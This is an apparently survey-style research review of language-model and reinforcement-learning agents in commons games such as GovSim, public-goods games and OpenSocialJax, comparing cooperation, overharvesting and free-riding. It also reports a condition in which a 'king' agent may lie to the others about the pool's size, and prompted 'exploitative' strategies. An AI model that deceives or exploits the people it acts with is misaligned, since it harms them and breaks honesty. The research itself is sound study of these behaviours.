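When selfish agents earn nothing in Cleanup, the cause may be their incentives or a failure to learn. The usual check is to train the same kind of agent on a common reward. If that works, the game is at least learnable. But it doesn't rule out a failure to learn by the selfish agents, because a common reward also makes cleaning easier to discover. The cleaner gets a reward as soon as anybody eats an apple. Willis and colleagues separate the two explanations better by teaching agents to clean first and then leaving their rewards selfish.

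Another check is to change the incentives and see whether the agents respond. In Melting Pot, selfish agents earned far more when the map had rooms they could defend. In *SocialJax*, similar walls raised selfish agents' return only from 67 to 71. The maps and training methods differ, but walls should make restraint more worthwhile for an agent that can guard an entrance. The *SocialJax* agents may not have learned to guard entrances, in which case some of their overharvesting comes from a lack of skill.

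Schelling diagrams depend on the choice of policies in Cleanup as well as in Commons Harvest. In *SocialJax*, the defectors in Cleanup did not clean, and apples grew only with at least three cooperators. In Willis and colleagues' diagram, the defectors usually cleaned too, but waited until the river was dirtier, and the group's reward jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two. Both diagrams show a social dilemma, but they differ in how many cooperators the group needs.

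Whether the mushroom game is a dilemma may depend on the choice of policies. Willis and colleagues concluded that their version is not one because the group did best with one defector, which violates their definition. *SocialJax* classifies its version as a dilemma, but its defectors were trained on individual rewards, like the agents in Willis and colleagues' experiment that ate red mushrooms against their own interests. The rules differ somewhat, so *SocialJax* may still be right about its own version. A good test would be to train its selfish agents with a gradually growing group, as Willis and colleagues did, and redraw the diagram.

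Researchers can look for policies that a diagram has left out by training a new agent to do as well as possible against a given mixture. Leibo and colleagues did something similar when they trained selfish agents directly on Melting Pot scenarios. In Cleanup with three free riders, these agents still earned nothing, while group-rewarded agents that had never seen the scenario earned up to 28. Failing to find a better policy is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

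The payoff table of a familiar game can understate a selfish agent's advantage once the game is played on a grid. In Melting Pot's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, eight agents collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting, and receive the usual payoffs when they meet. A defector gets 4 from meeting a cooperator, and another cooperator would get 3, an advantage of only a third. But among seven players that nearly always cooperated, a selfish visitor scored 21 to 31, while a visitor rewarded for the group's success scored about 6.

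The rest of the gap probably comes from the rule that removes the player with the lower payoff from the game for 200 steps. After a tie, the player hit by the beam leaves. A defector that meets a cooperator always stays and can look for another, while a cooperator may miss much of the episode. Counting meetings as well as rewards would show how much of the temptation to defect comes from the payoff table and how much from this rule.

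## Language-model agents sharing a resource (2024 to 2026)

The gridworld agents started with no information that apples grow back, and some trained for a billion steps. A large language model, by contrast, has usually been trained on text about fisheries and the tragedy of the commons before it plays. In a typical experiment, every agent is a copy of the same model. Each agent reads the rules in plain language, answers with a number and keeps written notes on earlier rounds. In many of the games, the agents can also talk to each other.

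Because the model's weights stay fixed during the game, a group of language-model agents can learn only from its notes, whereas the twelve agents in the 2017 commons game went through hundreds of collapses before they recovered. A language-model agent is also self-interested only to the extent that its prompt and earlier training make it so. One advantage for researchers is that they can ask a language model directly for its estimate of how much the group can safely harvest.

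### A month at the fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the game that most later work adapts. They call it GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each month goes as follows:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and all five catches happen at once.
2. The agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it freely.
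3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.
4. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the game continues, for up to twelve months.

With h tons in the lake, the group can catch h/2 without shrinking the stock. A full lake therefore supports a catch of 50 tons, or 10 per agent.

Suppose that four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20. They leave 40 tons, which double to 80. The sustainable catch is now 8 tons each. If all five catch 10 tons a month from then on, the stock drops to 60 tons and then to 20, and the agents empty the lake in the fourth month. The agents therefore have to recalculate the quota when the stock changes, as well as keep to it.

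The game is still a social dilemma for agents that calculate perfectly. If one agent takes an extra ton from a full lake, the next month's stock is two tons short, and the group must catch two tons less to refill it. If the five agents share that cut equally, each catches 0.4 tons less. The agent that took the extra ton still gains 0.6 tons overall, while the group as a whole loses one ton.

Piatti and colleagues wrote two more scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories that pollute a river. They worded the instructions to encourage neither cooperation nor greed.

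### What the models of 2024 did

Each model played five games in each of the three scenarios. A group that took exactly the sustainable harvest all year would have 120 in the last column.

| Model | Games that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average harvest per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
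| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

A harvest of 20 means the group used up the whole resource in the first month. These figures are for models from 2024, which newer models have since surpassed.

Talking helped. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that survived most often, the agents overused the resource by about 22% more. In most conversations the agents had agreed on limits at or below the sustainable harvest, much as the human groups in Janssen and Ostrom's experiments agreed to slow down. They hardly ever scolded one another. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort the remarks into types, and only 1% were excuses or punishments. (A human checker agreed with its labels 72% of the time.)

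In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of games that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest fell by almost half. The over-extraction was deliberate, because the prompt asked for it. In one game that Piatti and colleagues describe, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

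### Miscalculation in GovSim

Piatti and colleagues attribute poor results in the ordinary games mainly to the models' failure to foresee the consequences of their harvests. They gave each model sets of 150 short problems taken from the game. When a model had to choose a harvest without discussion, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models.

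That figure is less decisive than it looks, since a model may overharvest because it can't work out the limit or because it disregards it. Scores on two other tests, which asked only for the limit, accounted for 76% of the variation when the problem stated that everyone harvests equally and 82% when the model had to estimate what the others would do. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't prove that better arithmetic saved the fish. But the models also did better in the fishery than in the other two scenarios, although the incentives were identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier to follow because it has one quantity to track, while the pasture has both sheep and grass.

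The researchers then tried universalization, a remedy from moral philosophy that asks "What if everybody does that?" In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they told it that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent harvested 29 more units.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the prompt as a response to agents that may be unable to predict the long-term effects of their actions. But the prompt also states the sustainable threshold, so an agent that cannot calculate the threshold is given it. Researchers could ask the moral question without the number to test whether the question helps by itself.

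### Leaders and kings

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, kept the renewable resource from earlier studies and added elections. In a group of eight, four agents stand as candidates, with prompts that make them anything from altruistic to competitive. In each cycle, the candidates publish plans for the resource, the other four agents vote, and everyone sees the winner's plan before harvesting, though nobody has to follow it. A game lasts up to six cycles, and the stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3.

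The researchers ran 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including some groups of twenty. Groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than leaderless groups and harvested 55.4% more in total. The results for GPT-4o in groups of eight, with instructions to be truthful, show where the advantage came from:

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
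| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Always the same competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 |
| Always the same prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 |

Elected leaders did better than the average permanent leader, but here a permanent leader who cared about the group did better still. Elections probably helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the agents' prompts rather than from leadership. Every agent in a leaderless group has a neutral prompt, but an elected group always includes at least one candidate whose prompt tells it to care about the others, and candidates also harvest. Testing a leaderless group with the same mixture of prompts would separate the two effects.

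*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent power over the resource. Four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its original size, for at most twelve rounds. Three of them may take up to $30 each. The fourth, either a boss or a king, sees what they took before choosing how much to take. A boss has the same $30 limit, but a king may take everything that remains. In another version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

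Borah tested eleven models. For the six in the main table, with five games per version, the percentage of games that lasted all twelve rounds was:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

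It is tempting to put these collapses down to greed, but the payoffs don't support that for a king who strips the pool early. In each round an agent earns

z/3 + P/4,

where z is what it takes and P is what the whole group leaves in the pool. If everyone takes $15, the pool stays full and the king earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20 per round. If the king instead takes the whole $75 that the others left, it earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. The grab is worthwhile only in the last round.

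Kings run by GPT-4o-mini took 96% of the remainder on average, and their pools collapsed after one round. The four agents together earned 42, while the average agent in the game of equals earned 258. Those kings hurt themselves as well as their subjects, so if they were trying to maximise their own payoff, they planned badly.

In the surviving games that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a calculating self-interested player would. This is better evidence of deliberate over-extraction than the early collapses are.

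The payoffs also make the efficiency score that Borah takes from GovSim misleading. The score is highest for groups that take the full sustainable harvest, but a group earns the most if nobody takes anything, because taking $3 earns an agent 1 and lowers the shared part of every agent's payoff by 0.75. GPT-5 agents of equal rank got a perfect score but earned 925 in total, less than the 1,052 earned by GPT-4o agents, which scored 0.81.

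### Too little for everyone

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only how fast the resource renews. Four copies of one model act as households that produce some electricity and share a reserve. Their prompt tells each to keep its own supply going and warns that drawing heavily on the reserve can reduce what the group has later. They cannot talk or see what the others have taken, and they don't know that the game ends after 24 rounds.

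The reserve grows by rS(1 − S/K) per round, where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r sets the speed. Growth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. The researchers started it at that point, with 30 of 60 kilowatt-hours, and gave the households a combined need of 11 per round. They measured the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level:

| Fastest growth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
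|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Each figure is an average of ten games, and the full study included 180 games. At the slowest growth rate, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve at some point.

Ignoring wear on the reserve, the households could have prevented this by cutting their use by about 5%. At a growth rate of 9.17, they were short by 1.83 kilowatt-hours per round, or about 0.46 each. Every household used 10 per night and could switch off some of its appliances.

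Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also computed what purely selfish players would do. With a discount factor of 0.95, these players preserved the reserve, but at 0.90 they drained it about as badly as the models did. Self-interest therefore explains the depletion only if the players are also fairly impatient. Poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews and a failure to coordinate could each produce the same depletion, and the researchers say they cannot distinguish these causes with their experiment.

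In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a GovSim fishery and can propose binding laws, written as short computer programs, that may limit catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. A software check tests each law and shows what it would do. If a majority approves, the law applies in later rounds too. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and starves once its catch and savings no longer cover this.

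Eight models played five games in each condition, with and without laws. Rehm counted the games that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving:

| Condition | Sustainable catch at the end (five agents need 35) | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strain | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points under abundance. The p-value was 0.035, but it rose to 0.21 after a correction for testing six comparisons, so the improvement could be due to chance. (A game also counts as a success if the group expelled somebody, as long as nobody starved.)

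Under fatal scarcity, the lake can feed exactly four agents, so the group must expel one, live on savings or let somebody starve. Across all three conditions, 17% of proposed laws would have expelled a named member. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Of the 118 expulsion proposals under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two agents, more than was needed to keep the lake healthy.

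Votes were only part of the problem, since survival reached only 15% even when one agent could pass laws alone and every expulsion law passed. Extended reasoning raised survival to 27.5%, as did a starting fund of 100 units that the agents could distribute by law. A group that fishes carefully falls short by at most seven units per round, so the fund could cover the shortage for all twelve rounds. Yet only 10 of the 40 groups that had the fund kept all five members alive. The rest must have overfished or failed to share out the fund in time.

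### How much depends on the wording

Rehm took an expulsion law from one of the games and put slightly different versions to the vote. The law received 8% of votes when the ballot showed that it would immediately remove a named agent, and 55% when the removal would happen in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most of them had understood the law.

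Single sentences had even larger effects. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A sentence about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. The survival rate in a commons game may therefore reflect the prompt more than any lasting disposition of the model.

Montero-Porras and colleagues make this case most directly, with the one-shot extraction game described at the beginning of the report. They filled in a number for the player in advance and presented it in four ways. One of the numbers was 26, which nothing in the game recommends: if all four players took 26 tokens, the tokens would be worthless. Without explaining its choice, each model picked that number with the following probability:

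| Model | "pre-selected for you" | "has been pre-filled" | "select whatever number you prefer" | "The system suggests" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Qwen went from never choosing 26 to nearly always choosing it after a change in wording that most people would consider trivial. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that such results depend on the combination of model and prompt, and that the wording matters more than the model. Their data support the first claim better than the second. GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the suggested 26 and Llama practically never did, whatever the wording. Across all six numbers tested, the average pull towards the suggestion ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 depending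 on the wording. Its standard deviation under any one wording was about 0.4, partly because the models differed. When the suggestion was 18, which is close to the equilibrium amount, Llama chose it almost every time under three of the wordings and never under the fourth.

Results in GovSim also depend on wording. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested four models under unchanged rules, adding statements about how much the agents liked, trusted or listened to one another. In groups of three, the agents managed the fishery clearly better with friendly statements than with hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Compared with no statements, friendly ones improved results for some models and worsened them for others, and even describing the relations as neutral changed the results.

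One objection to the claim that these games mostly measure prompts is that the extraction experiment covers a single choice with reasoning switched off, so the players never see a stock decline. Another is that people also follow suggested amounts at first. In an earlier study by Montero-Porras and other researchers, this effect faded over repeated rounds once the suggestion was gone. The one-shot experiment cannot show whether it would also fade for language models.

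Prompt sensitivity casts doubt on figures such as GPT-4o's 53% survival rate, which might have been very different with another wording, but it is less of a problem for comparisons that hold the prompt fixed. In the energy game, the households had the same instructions throughout and drained the reserve only when they used it faster than it could renew. A different prompt might change the point at which depletion begins, but the wording cannot explain why the households drained the reserve in some conditions and not in others.

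The effect of the sentences Rehm added to the prompt also depended on the state of the fishery, and it was largest when there was too little fish for everyone. Under abundance, where expelling a member helps nobody, agents' support for their own removal varied by at most nine percentage points across five versions of the prompt, including those about duty and self-interest. Under fatal scarcity, it varied by almost 90 points.

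## Whether more capable language models cooperate more

In the 2024 fishery games, the models that were best at choosing a sustainable catch also kept the fish alive longest, which suggests that more capable models would cooperate more. But a model that understands a game well may see that it can earn more by leaving the restraint to others. In 2017, larger networks defected more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack.

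In the earlier games, agents had more reason to hold back when they kept more of the benefit themselves, so understanding a game better could lead a model to cooperate more or less.

### Reasoning models and a public good

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and its members share it equally, so in a pool of seven, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

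Before contributing, each agent chooses between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members can spend tokens after contributing to reward or punish each other. A reward costs the giver 1 token and adds 1 to the target's earnings, while a punishment costs 1 and takes away 3. Agents cannot talk, and their labels change every round, so they cannot build a reputation. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes.

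| Model | Average contribution | Share of free riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
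| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation, and the results for the two o1 models fit that conclusion well.

The results for o3-mini fit less well. The model was tested at three levels of reasoning effort, and it contributed more when it reasoned longer. Its earnings nevertheless fell, and at the highest setting the agents earned less than if nobody had contributed. Average contributions of 12.6 should have brought average earnings to 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5, but actual earnings were 10.6 tokens lower. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so punishment must account for the difference. Each punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, so the agents must have imposed more than two and a half each per round. Free-riding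 also reduced the group's earnings, but by less than punishment did.

The researchers based their game on a human experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Most of the ordinary models cooperated but almost never punished, so their results give little evidence of how they would respond to a determined free rider.

All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the comparison partly reflects one company's training. This is less of a concern because OpenAI's ordinary models contributed more than its reasoning models. A harder problem is that the prompt gave the agents a payoff formula but no goal. Two models may understand the game equally well and still behave differently, because one that tries to maximize its own payoff will free-ride, while one that tries to maximize the group's total will contribute.

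### Strategies written in advance

Groups of language-model agents are usually small because each agent must query the model every round. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided these repeated queries by asking models for complete strategies before play began. They explained the game in the prompt and asked for either a "collective" or an "exploitative" strategy, without defining either word. The model described its strategy in ordinary language, and this description was then turned into a program that could play without further queries. The researchers collected 512 strategies of each kind from six models and had them play in groups of up to 256.

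One of their three games is a shared resource with a simple rule. In a group of n players with a stock S, a cooperator takes S/(2n) per round and a defector takes twice as much. If S′ is left after the harvest and the resource can hold at most K, the next stock is

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/K), up to the limit K.

If everyone cooperates, a full stock of 100 falls to 50 and then grows back to 100. If half the players defect, the players leave 25, which grows to 62.5. In the next round they leave about 15.6, which grows to 42.

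| Share of players who keep cooperating | Stock after 1 round | After 2 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Three quarters | 84 | 75 | 44 |
| Half | 62.5 | 42 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resource dies out if fewer than two thirds of the players cooperate. When a share c of them cooperate, the group leaves cS/2 of a stock S. A small stock nearly triples as it regrows, so it changes by a factor of about 3c/2 each round, which is less than 1 when c is below two thirds.

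An individual player still gains by defecting. In a group of four, a player that always defects against three steady cooperators harvests about 288 over the game's 20 rounds, compared with 250 if it had cooperated too. Each of the others drops from 250 to about 144. Defecting in the last round harms nobody, because a player's harvest depends only on the current stock and its own choice. Since everyone knows when the game ends, a sensible group would preserve the resource for 19 rounds and harvest everything in the last.

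### What newer models wrote

Willis and colleagues report that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put their own gain first. In the resource game, groups of strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini got close to the worst possible score unless most were collective. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, two older models without extended reasoning, did better when most strategies were not collective.

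The newer models may have followed the instruction more closely. The researchers measured the distance between the averages of each model's collective and exploitative strategies, relative to the variation within each set. In a public-goods game, this distance was 1.6 for Gemini and 1.4 for Claude, but only 0.1 for Mistral, whose strategies hardly changed with the prompt. A model that ignores the word "exploitative" will look cooperative when users ask it to exploit others. Responding to the prompt also helped when the instruction was to cooperate, since only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best possible result in the resource game at every group size.

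Extended reasoning alone doesn't explain the pattern. DeepSeek R1 is also a reasoning model, yet its exploitative strategies cooperated enough in the public-goods game to earn the group a good total. This result may depend on the prompt's wording, because R1's strategies changed more than any other model's when the researchers tried a prompt adapted from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The Llama and Mistral strategies are also a biased sample. Both models failed to turn some of their descriptions into working programs, so the strategies that remained were probably the simpler ones.

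GPT-5 Mini also failed because some of its strategies wrongly assumed that players would take turns, a mistake unrelated to greed. In a game where at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, these strategies expected even-numbered players to contribute in even rounds, although the prompt had ruled out such arrangements because players could not communicate. When the others missed their supposed turns, the strategies defected to punish them, and groups of 16 or more did extremely badly.

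### Copying the winners

To model how people might choose AI assistants, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the six models and one of the two kinds of prompt. After every round of games, the 64 most successful users kept their strategies. The others copied the model and prompt of a user in the population, with higher earners more likely to be copied. Sometimes they also changed what they had copied at random. Each simulation ended after 200 rounds of copying, or earlier if one combination of model and prompt reached 75% of the population.

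In the public-goods game, exploitative Claude strategies were the most common at the end of all 100 simulations, whether users played in groups of 4 or 64. In the resource game with groups of 4, collective strategies, mostly Gemini's, won every simulation, and the final population achieved 73% of the possible improvement over the worst outcome. With groups of 64, exploitative strategies won every simulation, and the population achieved 5%.

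Small groups vary more in their mix of cooperators and defectors, which helps explain the difference. In a rough calculation where half the population always cooperates and half always defects, about 31% of randomly formed groups of 4 contain at least three cooperators, enough to preserve the resource, but fewer than 1% of groups of 64 contain the required two thirds. Cooperators in the successful small groups earn enough for others to copy them. Large groups nearly all have a similar mix, so the main difference in earnings is that a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator in the same group.

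If users switch to whichever model earned more, a developer whose model cooperates could lose users to one whose model defects, even if no model prefers defection. The simulation leaves out communication and the expense or effort of switching, both of which might slow this kind of selection.

### Hidden rules in Cleanup and Harvest

*OpenSocialJax*, released in October 2026, tests much newer models in games adapted from *SocialJax*. Five agents share a map for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same, and the agents carry their notes from one trial to the next, so they can learn from earlier attempts. They cannot talk to each other, and each is told in its prompt that only its own score counts.

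In OpenCleanup, waste in the river comes in five colours and three shades. An agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order, and it has to discover which of the 16 ordered pairs work. Dark waste needs two treatments before an agent can clear it, which gives a team a reason to divide the work. In OpenHarvest, an apple's points and how quickly another grows in its place both depend on its colour and ripeness. The agents have to discover these values, but the prompt includes the rule that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial.

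Each of eight models played in teams of five copies, with three different maps and sets of rules per game. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. Nearly every model improved after the first trial of OpenCleanup, largely because the agents spent less time testing tools, but the improvement then faded for several models.

Cleaning also became concentrated among fewer agents. In teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning stayed high and returns held up, so these agents had apparently specialised. Teams of OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna cleaned and earned less in later trials, as did teams of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. One GPT-6-Sol agent noted that it had collected 44 apples by harvesting while others cleaned, up from 12 in the previous trial. A GPT-6-Luna agent cleared 49 squares in one trial and ate no apples.

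Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, struggled with the task itself. Its teams took an average of 324 steps to clear their first square in the first trial, and more than half the working tools its agents made in later trials replaced ones they had just lost. These agents cleaned more with experience. Greater ability would probably help them contribute, but the GPT-6 agents cleaned less after they had learned how.

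### How the orchard died

No team kept the OpenHarvest orchard alive for a full trial. Dividing the average return per agent in the table by the average points per apple gives an estimate of how many apples each agent ate.

| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
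| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

GPT-6-Sol came second, but its agents did not eat noticeably more apples than those of the models below it. They picked more of their apples at the most valuable stage, which takes skill but does not by itself make more apples grow. Claude Opus 5.5's agents ate more apples and also timed their picking better, with timing accounting for more of the model's lead. By the end, the models had learned similar shares of the hidden payoffs, from 63% to 78%, so their results differed mostly because of how they used this knowledge.

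Agents can empty the orchard without harming anyone if they eat the last apples just before a trial ends, because the orchard is replanted before the next one. They could time this, since they were told that a trial lasted 400 steps and every prompt showed the current step. *OpenSocialJax* still counts such a harvest as depletion, because it measures the orchard's lifetime by the step at which an agent eats the last apple.

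This cannot excuse most of the teams, because all the models except Claude Opus 5.5 stripped the orchard early in every trial. A mixed team emptied it about as quickly. One of its agents noted that rivals had stripped every patch by about step 50 to 65, which left more than 80% of the trial to run.

Orchards lasted much longer with teams of Claude Opus 5.5, so a final harvest might explain some of their depletion. But orchard lifetimes peaked in the second trial and then fell. From the third trial on, nearly all the agents, which were copies of the same model, wrote that holding back was not worthwhile because others would take the apples. They understood the benefit of restraint but gave it up because they expected the rest to defect, which is fear in the sense used for matrix games. The agents had no way to make an agreement, and *OpenSocialJax* does not test whether a conversation would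 have saved the orchard.

### One cooperator among four other models

The researchers also put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with GPT-6-Sol, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In OpenCleanup, Claude's share of the cleaning grew over the trials, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical agents except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

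*OpenSocialJax* concludes that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good at its own expense. This is a little too strong. In one game, the Claude agent noted that three of its partners were also treating waste and only one never cleaned. The drop in the Claude agent's return also doesn't prove that cleaning was a sacrifice, because that return should be compared with what the agent would have earned in the same team if it had stopped cleaning.

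In the Schelling diagram for OpenCleanup, made with GPT-6-Luna agents told to be selfish or public-spirited, a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than a defector in a group with no cooperators, because without cleaning there are no apples. So even a selfish agent may do best by cleaning when its partners clean too little. The incentive to defect out of greed remained, since an agent earned more by free-riding on four cooperators than by joining them.

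In OpenHarvest, defectors earned a higher return than cooperators however many agents cooperated, and the Claude agent soon stopped leaving apples to regrow. Its return fell to the level of the other models. It also tried the time-out beam, but wrote that hitting the worst offender once or twice had not stopped that agent from overharvesting. A less capable agent might have kept leaving apples even though its rivals ate them.

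### Differences in instructions and settings

The experiments differed in the goals they gave agents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal, Willis and colleagues asked for exploitation or cooperation, and *OpenSocialJax* told agents that only their own points counted. An agent that free-rides in *OpenSocialJax* is following its prompt, while one that contributes without a stated goal may be following its training. Models may therefore rank differently from one experiment to another, even if the games are similar.

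Three maps per game are also too few to rank most of the models. The five trials on each map share the same rules and notes, so the 15 trials per game are not independent tests. In OpenHarvest, only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol clearly outperformed a simple program that ate apples as fast as it could. The one-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B could easily come from the choice of maps.

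The settings also differed between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran with extended reasoning switched off because its reasoning was otherwise too long, and Qwen3.5-4B had a limit on its reasoning. A clean test of ability would change one thing at a time, as the comparison of o3-mini's three settings did, and repeat each condition on many more maps.

### Preferences or mistakes

A model may take too much because it prefers the larger payoff or because it planned badly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate these explanations by estimating both from the same choices. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B in a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a common-pool game. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed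 the partner's rule.

Leaving aside inequality and environmental effects, which the full method includes, an agent values an outcome at

(1 − a)X + aY,

where X is its own earnings, Y is its partner's and a is its altruism. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and gives the partner 0.8. Contributing it changes the value by −0.5(1 − a) + 0.8a, which is positive if a exceeds about 0.38. An agent with a = 0.5 should therefore contribute everything, and one with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

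The method also allows for imperfect decisions. An agent may give later rounds too little weight, look only one round ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat its last action or choose at random. These errors produce different patterns of choices. For example, an agent choosing at random between 0 and 10 tokens would contribute 5 on average, so contributions that are nearly always zero suggest a preference. The researchers look for the combination of preferences and errors that makes the observed choices most likely.

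Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an estimated altruism close to zero in every game. On standard questionnaires about dividing money, however, they gave their own and the other person's payoff roughly equal weight. The difference persisted in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than their questionnaire answers predicted, so short-sighted planning cannot fully explain the difference.

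The same models acted very differently when the prompt told them what to care about. Their altruism in the games averaged 0.05 when they were told to care only about their own earnings and 0.93 when they were told to care only about their partner's. They were evidently able to choose generous actions, so incompetence probably doesn't explain their selfish choices without such instructions.

Errors still mattered, since estimating them together with preferences predicted new choices better than assuming nearly perfect decisions. But Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not uniquely separate the two. A low contribution can reflect little concern for the partner or little attention to later rounds, and a misunderstanding of the game that is not among the listed errors could look like a preference. The researchers also used only one wording for each game.

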